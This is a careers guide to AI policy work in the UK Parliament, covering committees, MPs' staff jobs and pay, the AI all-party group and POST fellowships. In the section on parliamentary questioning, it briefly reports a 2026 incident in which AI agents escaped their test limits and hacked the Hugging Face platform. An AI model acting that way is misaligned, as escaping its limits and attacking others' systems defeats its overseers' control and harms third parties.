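# Working on AI policy as a staffer or researcher in the UK Parliament

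## How Parliament deals with AI and who employs its staff

The UK Parliament makes laws, authorises taxation and public spending, and holds the government to account. It consists of the monarch, the House of Commons and the House of Lords. Voters elect the 650 members of the Commons (MPs), and most members of the Lords (peers) are appointed. Several thousand people work for these members, some as aides to a single politician and others as officials of either House. A few spend much of their time on artificial intelligence. They draft questions to ministers, brief members before debates, write research notes and help committees investigate.

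None of them works for the government, although newcomers often confuse it with Parliament. Mutebi (2025), in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST)*, a talk for researchers interested in policy work, devotes a slide to the difference. The government consists of the MPs and peers the Prime Minister picks to run departments and public services, and it answers to Parliament. Parliamentary staff help others question the policies that civil servants carry out for ministers.

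### What each House can do about AI

Parliament's strongest power is over law. Both Houses must normally agree to a bill, and members of either can propose amendments. In the Commons, a government with a majority usually defeats amendments it opposes. No party has a majority in the Lords, so ministers lose more votes there, but MPs can reverse those defeats and peers generally give way. For example, while the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 was going through Parliament, peers voted repeatedly for amendments to make AI developers disclose which copyright works they had used. MPs rejected them. The government conceded a duty to report on the subject, and the Act passed without the disclosure rule.

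Members have had little legislation on the most advanced AI to amend. The UK has no legislative framework for the safety of such systems, as *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out. That paper is by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) Committee, the group of MPs that examines the business department. The closest bill to such a framework in late 2026 was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require critical services such as health and energy to manage cyber threats, including those that AI makes possible.

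Most of the daily work is therefore questioning. MPs and peers put written and oral questions to ministers, and an urgent question can bring a minister to the chamber at short notice. In July 2026, peers used questions to press the government on its AI funding and strategy (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). Committee chairs also question ministers by letter. On 4 September, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, sent the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked what the government made of a July incident in which AI agents belonging to the developer OpenAI escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. She also asked what reporting rules applied and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.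 She gave Narayan two weeks to reply and said she intended to publish his answer.

Three days later, the minister made a written statement to both Houses, though her letter may not have prompted it. In the statement, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) described the summer's incidents, including one at the government's own AI Security Institute, and listed what ministers were doing, including spending £115 million on two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a response team for incidents involving AI agents. He did not say in the statement whether voluntary commitments were enough. Questions put information on the record, but the minister decides how much to give.

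Debates bind ministers even less. Members make their case and a minister replies, but the government usually doesn't have to act. The reply does go into the official record, and a good staffer will quote it to the next minister.

Select committees, which are cross-party groups of MPs, peers or both, have more time. They hold inquiries in which they gather written evidence, question witnesses in public and publish recommendations, which the government can reject. *Core Tasks of Select Committees*, the Liaison Committee's page for a current review of how Commons committees work, lists policy, strategy, spending and public appointments as the things those committees scrutinise.

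Neither House can run AI policy, as the example of the AI Security Institute shows. Ministers founded it in 2023 to test advanced models and to work with developers on making them safer before release. After its own incident, the institute halted the relevant testing, investigated and published the results. No committee could have ordered any of that, though one could call the institute in afterwards to explain itself. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) Committee took evidence from the institute and AI companies in October, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee accepts the constitutional position, writing that the institute is not a regulator and that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. Parliament could pass an Act giving officials a legal right of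 access to new models, which they lack, but ministers would still be in charge of how the institute used its powers.

### Working for a politician or for the House

Applicants first choose between two kinds of employer. This choice matters more than their choice of subject because it determines whose aims the work serves and whether they may take a side.

An MP is the legal employer of their own staff. A staffer usually shares the party's outlook and can help make a case, for example in a speech calling for an AI bill or in an amendment to one. Public funds pay the salary, within limits set by the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA), and cover parliamentary work but not campaigning. If the MP loses the seat, the staffer loses the job. Peers hire aides too, but they have no staffing budget like an MP's, so those posts are scarcer and often part-time.

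House staff work for the Commons or Lords administration and keep their jobs when parties gain or lose seats. They are not civil servants. They include the teams that support select committees, researchers in the two Houses' libraries, and staff at the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which writes research briefings for both Houses. House staff serve every party, so the same researcher may brief a Labour MP who wants AI legislation and a Conservative who thinks it would be a mistake, and both need to be able to trust the briefing.

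House staff have to write impartially, down to individual sentences. Mutebi, who works at POST, tells its authors to show balance, attribute claims, offer no opinions and be clear about uncertainty. Their briefings have to be scientifically as well as politically impartial. If a member asks whether advanced AI could escape human control, a House researcher can explain what the evidence supports, where experts disagree and how strong each study is, but cannot recommend how to vote. An MP's staffer can, and the MP will often want them to. House staff also have to keep party-political activity outside work from compromising their impartiality. How strict the limits are depends on the post, so anyone with a council seat or a combative political account online should ask before applying.

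This is a drawback for people who come to the subject because of strong views on AI risk. Some will find it intolerable to know the field well and never say what ought to happen, while others will decide that a briefing which members of all parties read is worth more than a speech for one of them. It is better for applicants to know which group they belong to before they apply.

People do move between the two kinds of work, though nobody seems to publish how many. Moving in either direction means applying afresh to a different employer. Going from the House to an MP's office is simpler in principle because no impartiality rule prevents it, although the MP may want some sign of political sympathy. A former staffer applying to the House brings useful knowledge of how members work, and having worked for a politician does not in itself disqualify them. But they have to give up active partisanship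 and persuade a panel that the change is genuine, which is harder with a long public record of attacking political opponents. Mutebi's careers advice lists w4mp, the jobs site for people who work for MPs, beside the Civil Service's own site, a small sign of how the impartial side regards political offices.

### Who scrutinises AI since DSIT's abolition

House staff keep their jobs when governments change, but the subjects they cover can be reassigned. From 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led the government's work on AI, and one Commons committee scrutinised the department. In July 2026, after Andy Burnham became Prime Minister, the government announced that it would abolish DSIT and split its work among three departments.

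The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out the new arrangement. The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government drives the overall strategy. Science and innovation went to the business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The culture department regained "Digital" in its name and took on telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service. Onwurah argued early on, in Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026), that the receiving departments might lack the capacity to give these subjects proper attention.

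The committees had to change with the departments, because a committee loses its formal subject when its department closes. The Commons creates its departmental committees through standing orders, its permanent written rules, and lists them together in Standing Order No. 152, according to the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament. Under the 1979 text, in UK Parliament's *Select committees related to government departments*, committees already examined the "expenditure, administration and policy" of the main departments.

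The House was due to change the order on Monday 14 September 2026. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026), published the day before, described what MPs were about to agree:

- The Business and Trade Committee would become the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee and shadow the enlarged business department.
- The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee would become the Science and Technology Committee, with a formal remit over the Government Office for Science only. That office advises ministers on scientific evidence, and the committee had covered it alone before DSIT existed.

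The new names came into use within days. The notice for a hearing on 15 September, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026), still used the old name. By 24 September, the transcripts of that hearing appeared under the new one, as the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). The BIST Committee's November report used the standard wording for its remit, to "examine the expenditure, administration, and policy" of the new business department and its public bodies.

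Neither committee formally shadows the Cabinet Office, which is now responsible for AI strategy and the AI Security Institute. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee has traditionally examined that department, but AI has not been its main business. The BIST Committee has taken up AI anyway, and has one good basis for doing so, since Narayan's post spans the Cabinet Office and the business department. When the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to him about AI regulation in September, Narayan (2026) replied from the Cabinet Office, welcomed the committee's work on the subject and said he looked forward to meeting Byrne in October.

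The science committee still looks at work across government, although its new remit is narrower. Its old remit included examining whether decisions in all departments rested on sound scientific evidence, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee*. In October the Science and Technology Committee had nine inquiries open and was expecting ministers from the culture, health and education departments as witnesses. In November its members questioned the government's candidate to chair Research England, which funds university research, and promised to watch how he dealt with AI, according to Salmon (2026) in *Science committee endorses Christopher Smith for next chair of Research England*. On 4 December the chair of "the technology committee", presumably Onwurah, called for urgent regulation of AI's threat to encryption, according to Politics Home's *Urgent Regulation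 Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026).

Four other committees cover part of the subject. The Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee scrutinises the culture department, so it deals with AI where it affects the creative industries and online safety. Lords committees mostly cover themes rather than departments, so DSIT's abolition affected them less. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee covers media and digital policy, and reported in 2024 on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The Lords Science and Technology Committee covers research and technology. Its *Corrected oral evidence* (2024) records the first select committee hearing of Peter Kyle, then Science Secretary. Since September 2026 it has had the same name as its Commons counterpart, so applicants should check which House is advertising. The Joint Committee on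 Human Rights has members from both Houses and considers AI where it affects rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination.

Ministers had not settled the boundaries among themselves either. On 13 October, nearly three months after the reorganisation, the culture committee's chair, Dame Caroline Dinenage, wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries (*AI and copyright*, House of Commons, 2026). She first asked where ministerial responsibility now lay for AI and copyright, one of the most bitterly fought issues in British AI policy. The culture department had said it would work with others on the subject, but she could not tell which minister or department led. She also asked when a consultation on digital replicas of artists, originally due that summer, would begin.

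Job seekers can thus learn more about how much AI work a committee's staff do from its list of open inquiries than from its title, which is a poor guide. An MP's staffer drafting a question may first need to find out which department will answer it.

The table includes one employer outside Parliament. All-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) are informal groups of MPs and peers who share an interest. They have no official status, and an outside organisation often acts as their secretariat, running their meetings and publications.

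| Employer | Who hires | Whom the job serves | Is it political? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An MP | The MP | That MP | Yes, usually in line with the party |
| A peer | The peer | That peer | Usually, though some peers belong to no party |
| House of Commons: committee teams, Commons Library | Commons officials | MPs of every party | No |
| House of Lords: committee teams, Lords Library | Lords officials | Peers of every party and of none | No |
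| POST | POST's managers | Members of both Houses | No |
| An APPG's secretariat | The organisation that runs it | The group, and often the organisation's own aims | Cross-party, but it may campaign on the issue |

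## Working for an MP or peer, and with the all-party group on AI

MPs hire parliamentary assistants, often known as researchers, to help with their work at Westminster. An assistant writes speeches and briefings, drafts questions to ministers, answers letters about policy and meets campaigners who want the MP's support. Much of the rest is office work. The graduate careers service Prospects lists ordering stationery and making travel arrangements among an assistant's duties, as well as drafting amendments.

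An MP's small team has to fit AI in alongside everything else the MP deals with. *Members*, a written answer by the MP Charlotte Nichols (2026) on IPSA's behalf, gives figures for 2024–25 that add up to about 3,900 staff, or six per MP. Just over 1,000 had research jobs. Twice as many had "executive" jobs, which are mostly casework for constituents. The average MP therefore has one or two people to cover every policy subject. These staff are usually busiest on Tuesdays and Wednesdays, when many of the week's questions and committee meetings fall.

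Some of the work is more technical than newcomers expect. Imogen Watson, who has worked for MPs and now briefs Labour members for a pooled research service, told the policy website Smart Thinking that her best experience was working on amendments to a Finance Bill. She had to work out how each change would alter the original wording, then learn to draft precise text herself. An assistant whose MP wants to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would do the same.

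### From a vague question to a useful one

Written questions are the easiest part of the job to judge from outside, because Parliament publishes them with the answers. In July 2025 an MP asked the Science Secretary what he was doing to raise awareness of the potential risks of AI. Feryal Clark (2025), replying for the department eight days later in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that ministers were optimistic about AI but clear-eyed about the risks. She pointed to the National Security Strategy, an official analysis of long-term risks and the AI Security Institute. Both documents were already public, and she described the institute's purpose as informing governments, so the MP learned almost nothing from the reply.

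The question was at fault as much as the answer. Almost anything a government does can count as a "step" towards "awareness", and the MP had specified no audience, period or amount. A better draft would have been:

> To ask the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, how much his Department spent in 2024–25 on informing the public about risks from advanced AI, and on which campaigns.

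Clark would have had few ways to answer that. She could have given a sum and a list of campaigns, admitted that the department had spent nothing, or declined because it did not hold the figures or could not collect them at reasonable cost. The MP could have used any of these answers, for example by comparing a sum with what the department spent on promoting AI, or by arguing that a refusal suggested nobody was keeping track.

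The same thing happened in January 2026, when an MP asked what "ethical safeguards" the government planned for the future use of AI. The reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), listed existing laws and work already under way, and announced no new safeguard. After the summer's incidents, an assistant could ask the Cabinet Office how many times since 1 July developers had told the AI Security Institute about a model escaping its test limits, and whether any law had required them to. A minister could still dodge that question, but the evasion would be obvious and the MP could follow it up.

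The assistant can write it without knowing how to train a model, but needs to know what the institute does, which department runs it and that the companies' commitments are voluntary.

### Getting hired

The main place to look for jobs is w4mpjobs, a free site that the House of Commons funds and that gives priority to adverts from MPs and peers. MPs don't have to use it. *Managing your team*, from the regulator IPSA, encourages them to advertise every job but leaves the process to them, and Prospects warns that some vacancies are filled by word of mouth. Previous work for an MP, even a short internship or volunteering in a constituency office, therefore helps people hear about jobs, and it is also the experience MPs value most.

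Applicants normally send a CV and covering letter. Shortlisted applicants do a written exercise, an interview or both, usually with the MP and the most senior member of staff. According to Prospects, party membership isn't always essential, but sympathy with the party's aims is. Someone who interned for another party's MP early in their career can usually explain why, for instance that no MP from their own party had a seat nearby. MPs often prefer younger staff, so someone with five or more years in another profession may look overqualified.

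Nobody seems to publish current figures on competition. One former assistant estimated in about 2020 that each post drew around 200 applicants, and that anyone with the usual skills and experience might be in the top 15 per cent, which would still leave about 30 plausible candidates. W4MP, the guidance site linked to the jobs board, has an undated quote from a recruiter who had more than 100 applicants and thought "every one of them could do the job". Both suggest heavy competition, but neither is good enough evidence to calculate an applicant's odds.

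Older advice also treats unpaid work as a normal first step. W4MP's *Quick Tips to Help You Find a Job Working for an MP* calls working for little or nothing "the reality of gaining work for an MP". IPSA's current rules allow less of it. An employed intern must have a salary and a contract of no more than 12 months. Volunteers can receive only travel and subsistence costs and have no specific duties, so anyone an MP expects to do a defined job should ask for an intern's contract. Every new employee must also pass security vetting.

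### Pay

IPSA sets a pay range for each job, and the MP chooses a salary within it. The table gives IPSA's ranges for 2026–27 beside the median full-time pay that Nichols reported for 2024–25.

| Job | Range in London | Range elsewhere | Median in 2024–25 (London / elsewhere) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed intern | £24,785–£28,860 | £24,785–£28,860 | Not given |
| Parliamentary assistant | £28,114–£45,141 | £27,218–£41,448 | £33,000 / £32,000 |
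| Senior parliamentary assistant | £40,324–£64,677 | £36,175–£56,996 | £46,000 / £46,200 |
| Office manager | £37,219–£60,614 | £33,565–£57,096 | £50,000 / £45,113 |

Advice from about 2020 that still circulates puts an assistant's salary at £22,000 to £33,000, which is out of date. But applicants are unlikely to get the top of the new ranges. Most assistants probably earn less than the midpoint, even allowing for the medians being two years older than the ranges. IPSA tells MPs not to start people with little relevant experience in the upper half.

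MPs also have to pay all their staff from one budget. IPSA's *Provisional staffing budgets for 2026-2027* allows £296,080 for an MP in the London area and £276,540 for others, plus a new £4,000 for staff development, which an assistant might ask to spend on AI training. Staff received an automatic 3.5 per cent rise in April 2026 unless their MP opted them out, while MPs' pay rose by 5 per cent. Staff who answered a survey by the union Unite overwhelmingly rejected the 3.5 per cent offer, according to PoliticsHome's *Parliamentary Staff Overwhelmingly Reject Pay Deal Worth Less Than MPs’*.

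### Choosing a member

An assistant can do little about AI for an MP who has no interest in it or no opportunity to raise it. A seat on the BIST Committee, the Science and Technology Committee or the culture committee is a good sign, because the member will need preparation for hearings. So is a job as an opposition spokesperson on technology, because opposition parties have no civil servants to draft their policies and their spokespeople rely on their own staff. The best way to check whether a member's interest is real is to read their speeches and written questions in the official record.

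Former assistants disagree about working for a minister. One had assumed that a promotion made the assistant's job more important. This assistant had friends whose work became more interesting when their MPs were promoted, and some of those friends later became political advisers. Another assistant joined an MP who became a minister at the end of the first week, and had little to do for the rest of the year. Civil servants handled the policy, and a special adviser (a political appointee in the department) handled much of what was left.

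The second account fits better with how government works. An MP's staffing budget is for parliamentary work, and a department already has experts on its own subject. The two former assistants nearly agreed in the end that much depends on whether the minister has a special adviser and whether the assistant might get that job. Few applicants can count on getting it. An ambitious backbencher who wants to make a name on AI is usually a safer choice than a minister, and probably a better one than an MP who has served for 20 years and stopped asking questions. Candidates can ask at interview what the last assistant spent most of their time on.

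Peers are worth considering as employers because the government can lose votes in the Lords, but few can afford staff. UK Parliament's *House of Lords Members' Financial Support Explanatory Notes 2022-23* set a daily attendance allowance of £332 for members without a salary. Ministers and office holders could recover secretarial costs. Other peers could sponsor passes for three secretarial or research staff but received no specific funding to pay them, according to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Peers* (2021).

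Some aides therefore have another job. The *Register of Interests of Lords Members' staff* lists an aide to Lord Redesdale who is also head of parliamentary engagement at Zero Hour, a climate campaign. Applicants should ask who will pay them and whether the payer expects anything in return. Disclosure rules have recently become stricter in the Commons. All of the roughly 4,200 MPs' staff with parliamentary network accounts must now register outside interests, according to a January 2026 Standards Committee document. The old rule covered only the 2,000 or so with passes.

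Parties also employ people to work for their peers as a group. The Liberal Democrats' *Legislative and Political Adviser* (2024) advertised a post helping the party's peers with bills, at £32,000 to £35,000. The Labour Party's *Parliamentary Officer, Labour Peers Group, House of Lords* advertised a post with pay that could rise to £50,830 over three years. These jobs are steadier than working for one peer, though how much of the work concerns AI will depend on the party's priorities.

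### What can go wrong

Watson lost her job in 2017 when her MP stood down. Under IPSA's guidance, staff need two years' service to qualify for statutory redundancy pay, and most haven't been there that long. Nichols (2026), in *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority and Members*, put the median service of current MPs' staff at 528 days in March 2026. Annual turnover was 20.8 per cent, against 10.8 per cent in the nearest comparable jobs at IPSA. The July 2024 election explains part of the short service, since staff of MPs first elected then could have been in that office for at most 20 months by March 2026.

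Staff have weak protection when they fall out with the MP, because there is no manager above the MP to appeal to. They can ring a personnel advice service run by the Commons, and those who are bullied can complain to Parliament's independent grievance scheme. In the meantime, though, they may be sharing a small office with the person they complained about.

Jennifer Lees-Marshment's essay for IPSA, *Understanding workplace conditions*, cites surveys in which half of MPs' staff showed clinical levels of distress. It also describes 80-hour weeks and being permanently on call, but those descriptions draw on 66 interviews in four countries with prime ministers' advisers and civil servants who worked closely with them, so they are a poor guide to the hours in a backbencher's office. The distress figure is more worrying, and more relevant because it covers MPs' staff.

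Staff also risk having little control over what they work on. The MP sets the office's priorities, so an assistant who arrived to work on AI may spend a year on hospital closures because constituents are angry about them. A scandal involving the MP seems to harm staff less than newcomers fear. One former researcher who knew several staff whose MPs had been in scandals found that colleagues mostly felt sorry for those staff.

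### How much influence, and where it leads

Former assistants who recommend the job say that an MP may trust a staffer's advice more than almost anyone else's. The assistant suggests which subjects to take up, which experts to meet and sometimes how to vote. One former assistant considered at least two votes in two and a half years very high-impact, but this is a personal recollection and doesn't show that the advice changed those votes. MPs usually vote with their party, so an assistant's view on a vote matters most when the party allows a free vote or the MP is thinking of rebelling. Assistants more often influence what the MP asks and says, because the party controls that less.

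Another adviser, who knew the civil service better, guessed that a junior post there would do slightly more good than one in an MP's office, but thought the particular job and MP mattered more. On the available evidence, it makes sense to choose on that basis.

Much of the best-known careers advice on AI policy is about the United States. In *Many AI policy careers won’t matter* (February 2026), the careers charity 80,000 Hours tells beginners to get general experience before specialising, since most entry-level policy jobs won't focus on AI. It also recommends building a wide network, producing work they can show and watching policymaking up close. All of this suits an MP's office, where teams are so small that nearly everyone is a generalist. The charity thinks technical expertise matters less in most congressional jobs than in think tanks and federal agencies, and the same is probably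 true in Westminster.

Its advice on where to find influence applies less well in the UK. A member of the US House of Representatives can employ up to 18 permanent staff, enough for some to specialise, and Congress writes laws and budgets with much more independence from the executive than Parliament does. An MP's assistant mostly works on bills that ministers have drafted, and so is unlikely to shape an AI bill as a congressional aide might.

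Most people leave within a few years. Watson found that staff in an MP's office soon have little to be promoted to beyond running it. Former staff go into lobbying, charities, think tanks, journalism, the civil service and party jobs, and a few become special advisers or stand for election. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent unsafe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, sought applicants with this kind of background in a 2025 advert, *(UK) Policy Advisor*. It asked for at least two years in Parliament, the civil service, a relevant think tank or a public affairs firm. The salary was £55,000 to £85,000, and the minimum was £9,000 above the median for a senior parliamentary assistant in London. ControlAI would accept experience of AI safety, experience of another technical subject or an ability to learn quickly. Much of the job was persuading MPs and peers,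 which explains why ControlAI valued knowledge of how their offices work.

### The all-party group on AI

Staffers and outsiders can also work on AI policy through the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, which started in January 2017. The group's programme for 2026 and 2027, APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*, lists its co-chairs as Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer. The group has four other officers, and the programme lists another 30 MPs and 13 peers as members, including Liam Byrne, who chairs the BIST Committee.

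The group plans at least six evidence sessions a year, where invited speakers discuss a subject with members in Parliament. The 2026 programme included sessions on national dependence on American technology, driverless cars and AI in the welfare system. The law firm CMS attended the January meeting and wrote it up in *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). LeCun is one of the founders of modern AI, and few backbenchers could get an hour with him on their own.

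All-party groups have no official status, as the standard notice in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG* makes clear. The AI group cannot summon witnesses, and ministers don't have to respond to its findings. Members registered another group in the field in April 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data and Emerging Technologies APPG* (2026). The AI group's programme therefore overstates its position in calling it "the only permanent, authoritative voice within the UK Parliament" on AI. The programme also wrongly describes the group's secretariat, the Big Innovation Centre, a London research and consulting organisation, as appointed by Parliament. All-party groups choose their own secretariats.

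Organisations outside Parliament fund the group's secretariat. The February edition of *APPG Register Changes* (2026), a comparison of versions of the official register by the civic technology charity mySociety, lists secretariat services worth between £90,001 and £91,500 for October 2024 to October 2025. Nineteen organisations paid the Big Innovation Centre to provide them, including BT, Deloitte, Santander, the government agency Innovate UK and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The April edition lists a value of between £49,501 and £51,000 for 26 January to 20 October 2026, with the Big Innovation Centre as the only source.

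Many of the funders also advise the group. Its advisory board has 20 members, most of them from companies, including Meta. Two work on AI policy, at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The group's 2024–25 register entry lists 13 of the 20 members' organisations as having paid towards the secretariat, but not Meta or the Future of Life Institute. This doesn't prove that anyone bought a seat or chose a speaker, but an assistant who takes a briefing from the group should check who paid for it, as they would with any lobbyist's briefing.

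An assistant can attend the group's meetings for their MP, suggest speakers and questions, and turn what they hear into written questions or a speech. They will have more of this work if the MP is an officer of the group. Outsiders can sign up for events through the group's website and offer to give evidence. Universities can join the advisory board. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield Experts to Shape National AI Policy through APPG Advisory Board* describes how the head of its machine intelligence centre took a seat and four colleagues joined him to provide evidence. Anyone who wants a paid job running the group would have to apply to the Big Innovation Centre.

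## Working at POST or in the parliamentary libraries

POST, Parliament's science and technology office, opened in 1989 with support from the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that still pays for some of POST's fellows. It belongs to the same Commons research team as the House of Commons Library. POST's main product is the POSTnote, a short, referenced and peer-reviewed briefing. According to its *What we do*, it also identifies subjects Parliament will soon have to deal with and puts members in touch with academics.

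Advisers, who are employees specialising in a field, write the briefings with fellows, mostly PhD students on three-month placements. A typical section has several fellows under a junior adviser and a section lead, according to POST's *Current Opportunities*. A board of MPs, peers and outside experts oversees the work. Research Live's *Dr Lauren Sullivan appointed parliamentary research group chair* reports that POST announced ten new projects in a single quarter, on subjects including falling birth rates and cultivated meat. AI projects therefore compete for space with projects from the rest of science and social science.

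### Making a POSTnote

POST decides the fellow's subject before the fellow arrives. A member requests it or someone identifies it as a topic of interest, and the board agrees it at a meeting. Most fellows get no choice, though Garcia Valencia writes in *What's it like to do a fellowship in Parliament?*, an account of a placement that began in January 2026, that fellows occasionally get to choose between two subjects.

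Sam Money-Kyrle and Lydia Harris wrote POST's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment*, published in December 2025. The fellow who worked on it describes the placement in *Not-Proteins in Parliament*, a post on Blopig, a blog by Oxford protein researchers. The fellow is evidently Money-Kyrle, since the post thanks a supervisor called Lydia. The fellow normally studied proteins and small molecules, but on the placement had to find out how far UK workplaces had adopted AI, whether it was creating or destroying jobs, and how it was changing working conditions.

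Fellows read the published research and interview people from universities, government, industry and charities. POST depends on these interviews because it doesn't expect fellows to know the subject. Fellows find experts and weigh what each one says against the research and the other interviews.

The AI briefing shows why it is difficult to weigh evidence. According to the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research organisation, the briefing draws on its survey of 5,000 UK workers, which found that AI made work more intense, and its index of how ready each region was for AI, which found that automation created more jobs in the readier regions. A campaigner could use the first finding alone to argue that AI is bad for workers, or the second to argue that it is good for them. A POSTnote has to report both and indicate their limits. The survey records what workers say about their jobs,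 and regions that are ready for AI may have other advantages that create jobs anyway.

The fellow then has to fit all this into about 3,500 words. Colleagues at POST review the draft first, followed by outside experts and interested organisations. The AI briefing cited IFOW's findings, and one of IFOW's researchers reviewed the draft. Such a reviewer is well placed to catch mistakes but has an interest in how their organisation's work is presented. The fellow and supervisor decide which comments to accept, and it helps to have reviewers who disagree with one another.

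After publication, the fellow helps promote the briefing. It is hard to tell how many members then read it. POST says in a recruitment advert that parliamentarians widely use POSTnotes, but gives no figures. In another advert, the House of Commons says the research team's online content gets more than 19 million views a year. That total covers the whole team's output, and most of the readers must be outside Parliament, since MPs and peers would otherwise average more than 12,000 views each. w4mp, the site for MPs' staff, posted a link to the AI briefing, but that doesn't show that staff opened it. The best evidence would be a member quoting a POSTnote in a debate or a committee citing one in a report. Fellows can search the official record for both.

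### Writing for members

PhD students are used to writing for readers who know the field, but a draft for Parliament has to make sense to readers who don't. For example, an academic might write that "heterogeneous task exposure yields ambiguous net employment effects". A member needs something closer to "researchers disagree about whether AI will create more jobs than it destroys, partly because it can do some of the tasks in a job but not others".

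The other common failure is arguing a case, which can happen within a single sentence. "AI will wipe out clerical jobs and women will pay the price" is both a prediction and a complaint. In an earlier article on AI and work, POST made the same point by reporting that women do most clerical work and that, according to some studies, automation will make clerical jobs redundant. Readers can tell which part is a forecast and that it isn't POST's own.

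Mutebi and Garcia Valencia both advise attributing every claim, but an author can do that and still favour one side by choosing sources that support it. A briefing on advanced AI that quoted three researchers who fear losing control of it, and none who doubt the danger, would still be partisan. Giving a weak finding as much space as a well-supported one would also mislead members.

### The PhD fellowships

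A full-time fellowship lasts 13 weeks at 36 hours a week. Part-time fellows work at least 25.2 hours a week over a longer period. Most fellows work at POST, though it places some with the libraries or select committees.

Each scheme has its own funder and eligibility rules, and a student's university, subject or existing funding usually determines which ones they can apply to. The fellow on the AI briefing came through a scheme for students whose PhDs are funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder. That scheme and Nuffield's are the most likely routes for a computer scientist. The table also includes a regional scheme (Loughborough University, *Prestigious Parliamentary Fellowship scheme opens for applications*, 2026) and one for chemists (POST, *Royal Society of Chemistry Westminster Fellow*, 2026).

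| Scheme | Who can apply | Payment | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI policy internships | PhD students with UKRI funding | Funded, amount varies | Varies |
| Nuffield Foundation | PhD students past their first year and recent PhDs, in natural or social sciences | £7,000 | 5 November |
| Midlands Innovation | PhD students in social, life or health sciences at Birmingham, Leicester, Loughborough or Warwick | £8,128.50 | 31 May 2026 |
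| Royal Society of Chemistry | Members doing a PhD or just finished | £8,128.50 | 1 August 2026 |
| Ashok Kumar Fellowship | Chemical and process engineers, normally with a master's degree | £7,922.50 | Varies |

The Ashok Kumar stipend of £7,922.50 is about £609 a week over 13 weeks, or just under £17 an hour. A full year at that rate would be about £31,700, towards the lower end of the London range for an MP's parliamentary assistant. The fellow has to pay for accommodation and commuting out of the stipend, and some will still be paying rent at home. Nuffield's £7,000 is about £538 a week. Many schemes allow hybrid or remote work, which saves money, but Garcia Valencia strongly recommends going in, because many of the most interesting opportunities arose when someone happened to mention them in the office.

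Applicants fill in a form and write a sample POSTnote. They can choose any topic, but POST suggests asking whether it would publish a briefing on that topic in the next six to twelve months, and notes that a topic outside the applicant's research can show range. The protein researcher wrote two pages on the bill that became the Great British Energy Act 2025. The bill had just reached the Lords, so the application dates from autumn 2024, about a year before the AI briefing came out. About half of Garcia Valencia's interview was about the sample, and the panel cared less about its subject than about how the applicant had chosen it, organised the research and stayed impartial.

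POST warns applicants that their topic for the three-month fellowship is unlikely to match their research, though some fellows work in related fields. Garcia Valencia thinks this is deliberate, because someone new to a subject is more likely to explain it simply. For example, a protein researcher can be assigned AI, and an AI researcher cultivated meat. The fellowship is good training for policy work but an unreliable way to work on AI policy.

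### Residence and vetting

Fellows must have lived in the UK for at least three of the five years before POST makes its offers. The three years needn't be consecutive, but any trip abroad of more than a month counts as time away. A student who moved to the UK on 1 October 2023 would qualify only if offers went out on or after 1 October 2026, or later still if they had made long trips home. POST makes no exceptions, because anyone with less time in the country cannot get security clearance.

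Clearance begins after the offer and usually takes six to twelve weeks. A fellow whose clearance takes twelve weeks would need to begin it by 19 October 2026 to start on Monday 11 January 2027. The student in the example would also need a police certificate from the country they left, because they lived there for more than six months of the previous five years. Getting one can take several months, and POST cannot complete the clearance without it. A fellow in this position should request the certificate as soon as the offer arrives, and wait for clearance before paying for a room in London.

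### Thematic Research Leads

More senior academics can become Thematic Research Leads, who work for Parliament three days a week for two years while their universities continue to employ them. Parliament started with three in 2023. Leads work mostly with committee, library and POST staff, and only sometimes with members. Past leads have helped committees decide what an inquiry should cover, found specialist advisers, contributed to library briefings and run a simulated crisis for members, according to UK Parliament's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for the 2027–2029 Thematic Research Lead roles* (2026). Leads need to be in Westminster only about three days a month.

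The AI and Digital post for 2024–26 went to Varuna De Silva, then a reader in machine intelligence at Loughborough University. The university called the role highly influential when it announced the appointment, before there were any results to report.

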